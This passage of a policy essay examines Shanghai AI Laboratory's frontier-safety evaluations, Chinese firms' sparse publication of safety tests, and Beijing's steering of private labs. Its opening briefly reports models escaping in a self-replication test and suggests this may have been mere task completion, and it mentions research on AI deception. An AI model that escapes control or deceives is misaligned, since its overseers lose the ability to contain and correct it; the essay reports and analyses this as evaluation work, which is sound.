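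Liu and colleagues treat this as a dangerous response to a threat. But the scenario was about keeping a service running, so a model that escaped may only have been carrying out that task. The models they discuss here also come from the 2025 set, although the report appeared in 2026. They acknowledge a more general weakness, that determined attackers might get more out of the models than the tests did.

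These reports still provide information that China's private companies mostly do not publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests in private. Eight of the 13 models in the laboratory's update came from companies that SemiAnalysis covered, so outsiders now have some information about those models.

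But neither list of tested models includes the laboratory's own Intern models, which it covers in separate papers. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes its evaluation as covering scientific and general-purpose tasks. The conclusion of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) lists scientific, multimodal, agentic, general-purpose and time-series evaluations, and its plans for future work are about reliability, memory, checking and tools. The laboratory may well have tested these models for dangerous abilities too. But its most prominent safety reports are about other developers' products, and it has not yet had to give anything up for a red line that no model has crossed.

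This makes it more like a government safety institute than a cautious developer. A state loses little by being strict about models it doesn't own, as the US government was with Anthropic's in June 2026.

### State goal, researchers' interest or a way to gain standing?

Chinese officials approve of the laboratory's safety work. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the national planning agency praised the 45-degree law, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He also confirmed that the government supports the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Other state bodies also work on safety. For instance, a Beijing safety institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of tests for frontier risks (Tong, Zhao and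 colleagues, 2026).

It is often hard to tell what Chinese officials mean when they endorse AI "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In 2025, Shanghai's Party secretary told foreign guests that the city was "coordinating development with safety", in Concordia AI's translation. The Cairo Review translates what seems to be the same official formula as coordinating development and "security". An official who uses it could be referring to the danger of runaway AI, foreign spies or political unrest.

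The researchers seem to mean safety in the narrower sense. Their research on deception and self-replication is of little use for policing speech, and they publish remedies that failed. Individuals and small organizations also seem to matter a great deal. Zhou argued for more safety research in his first major speech as director. Concordia AI helped write the laboratory's framework and later Z.AI's, and SaferAI and METR helped with G42's. If governments had demanded these documents, the same few non-profits would probably not have been so important to writing them.

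International prestige is also a motive. China was absent when the new safety institutes of nine countries and the EU met as a network in November 2024, and a laboratory that publishes serious work in English gives foreigners someone to talk to. This seems to be working, since MERICS recommended that Europe engage with the laboratory. The laboratory launched its framework at China's main AI conference, where the premier gave the opening speech. Seeking prestige doesn't make the research insincere, and good safety work that a state funds for this reason is just as useful to everyone else.

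The evidence suggests that researchers who care about safety found a subject that also suited their sponsors. That arrangement could last for years without anyone learning what the sponsors would do if safety required sacrifices.

In July 2026 the laboratory launched a platform that connects its scientific models to experimental data and automated laboratory equipment (Dong and Sun, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台*). Such a system could speed up medicine, but it could also help someone make a pathogen. The laboratory's 2025 tests were least conclusive in biology and chemistry, and its 2026 update did not revisit those areas. If the laboratory published a test of this platform against its own yellow line, and limited access because of the result, that would be much stronger evidence than a framework.

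### Why Beijing steers private labs

China could take over its leading AI companies more easily than the United States could, but it has shown little interest in doing so. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Officials can influence a private lab through Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules and compulsory registration of models. They can also decide who gets government contracts and computing power. With these tools, the Chinese government would gain little from also owning the companies.

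Beijing could lose a lot by taking over private AI labs. Chinese labs compete for a small number of very good engineers, who might leave if a ministry took charge. The labs also need customers, and freedom to try designs that a committee would reject. Beijing has therefore told large state-owned firms to build more computing capacity and join projects with private labs, which draws the labs closer to the state while leaving them legally independent.

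Under the Shleifer-Vishny model, a less flattering reason for the same policy may be that a private lab's shareholders pay for much of what officials want from it.

Beijing's use of its control over AI developers suggests that it has given political content priority over frontier safety. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to keep their answers in line with "core socialist values", and many have had to register their models first. Frontier safety has mostly remained voluntary. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed domestic safety commitments, but Concordia AI found their public accounts of how they were meeting those commitments rather generic. The government could have ordered every developer to publish safety tests, but the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that it has not. It might be collecting results privately, which would give the public some protection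 but leave outsiders unable to check them.

Chinese companies have won users around the world by giving away their models' weights, which helps China's technological influence. As those models approach the frontier, they also become more dangerous in the wrong hands, and nobody can recall them once they are released. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think Beijing may soon tighten its rules. Doing so would give up some national advantage to reduce a risk, although the risk might be to the security of the state as much as to the public.

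The Cairo Review says Beijing could go beyond steering AI labs after a serious accident, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. It could also do so if a conflict broke out over Taiwan, an important lab refused official guidance, or an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, the government would probably start with stricter licences, guaranteed access to the models and direct instructions to managers. If it took over a lab because of an accident, it might put safety first, at least for a while, but if it did so because the Americans had pulled ahead, it would be in a hurry from the start.
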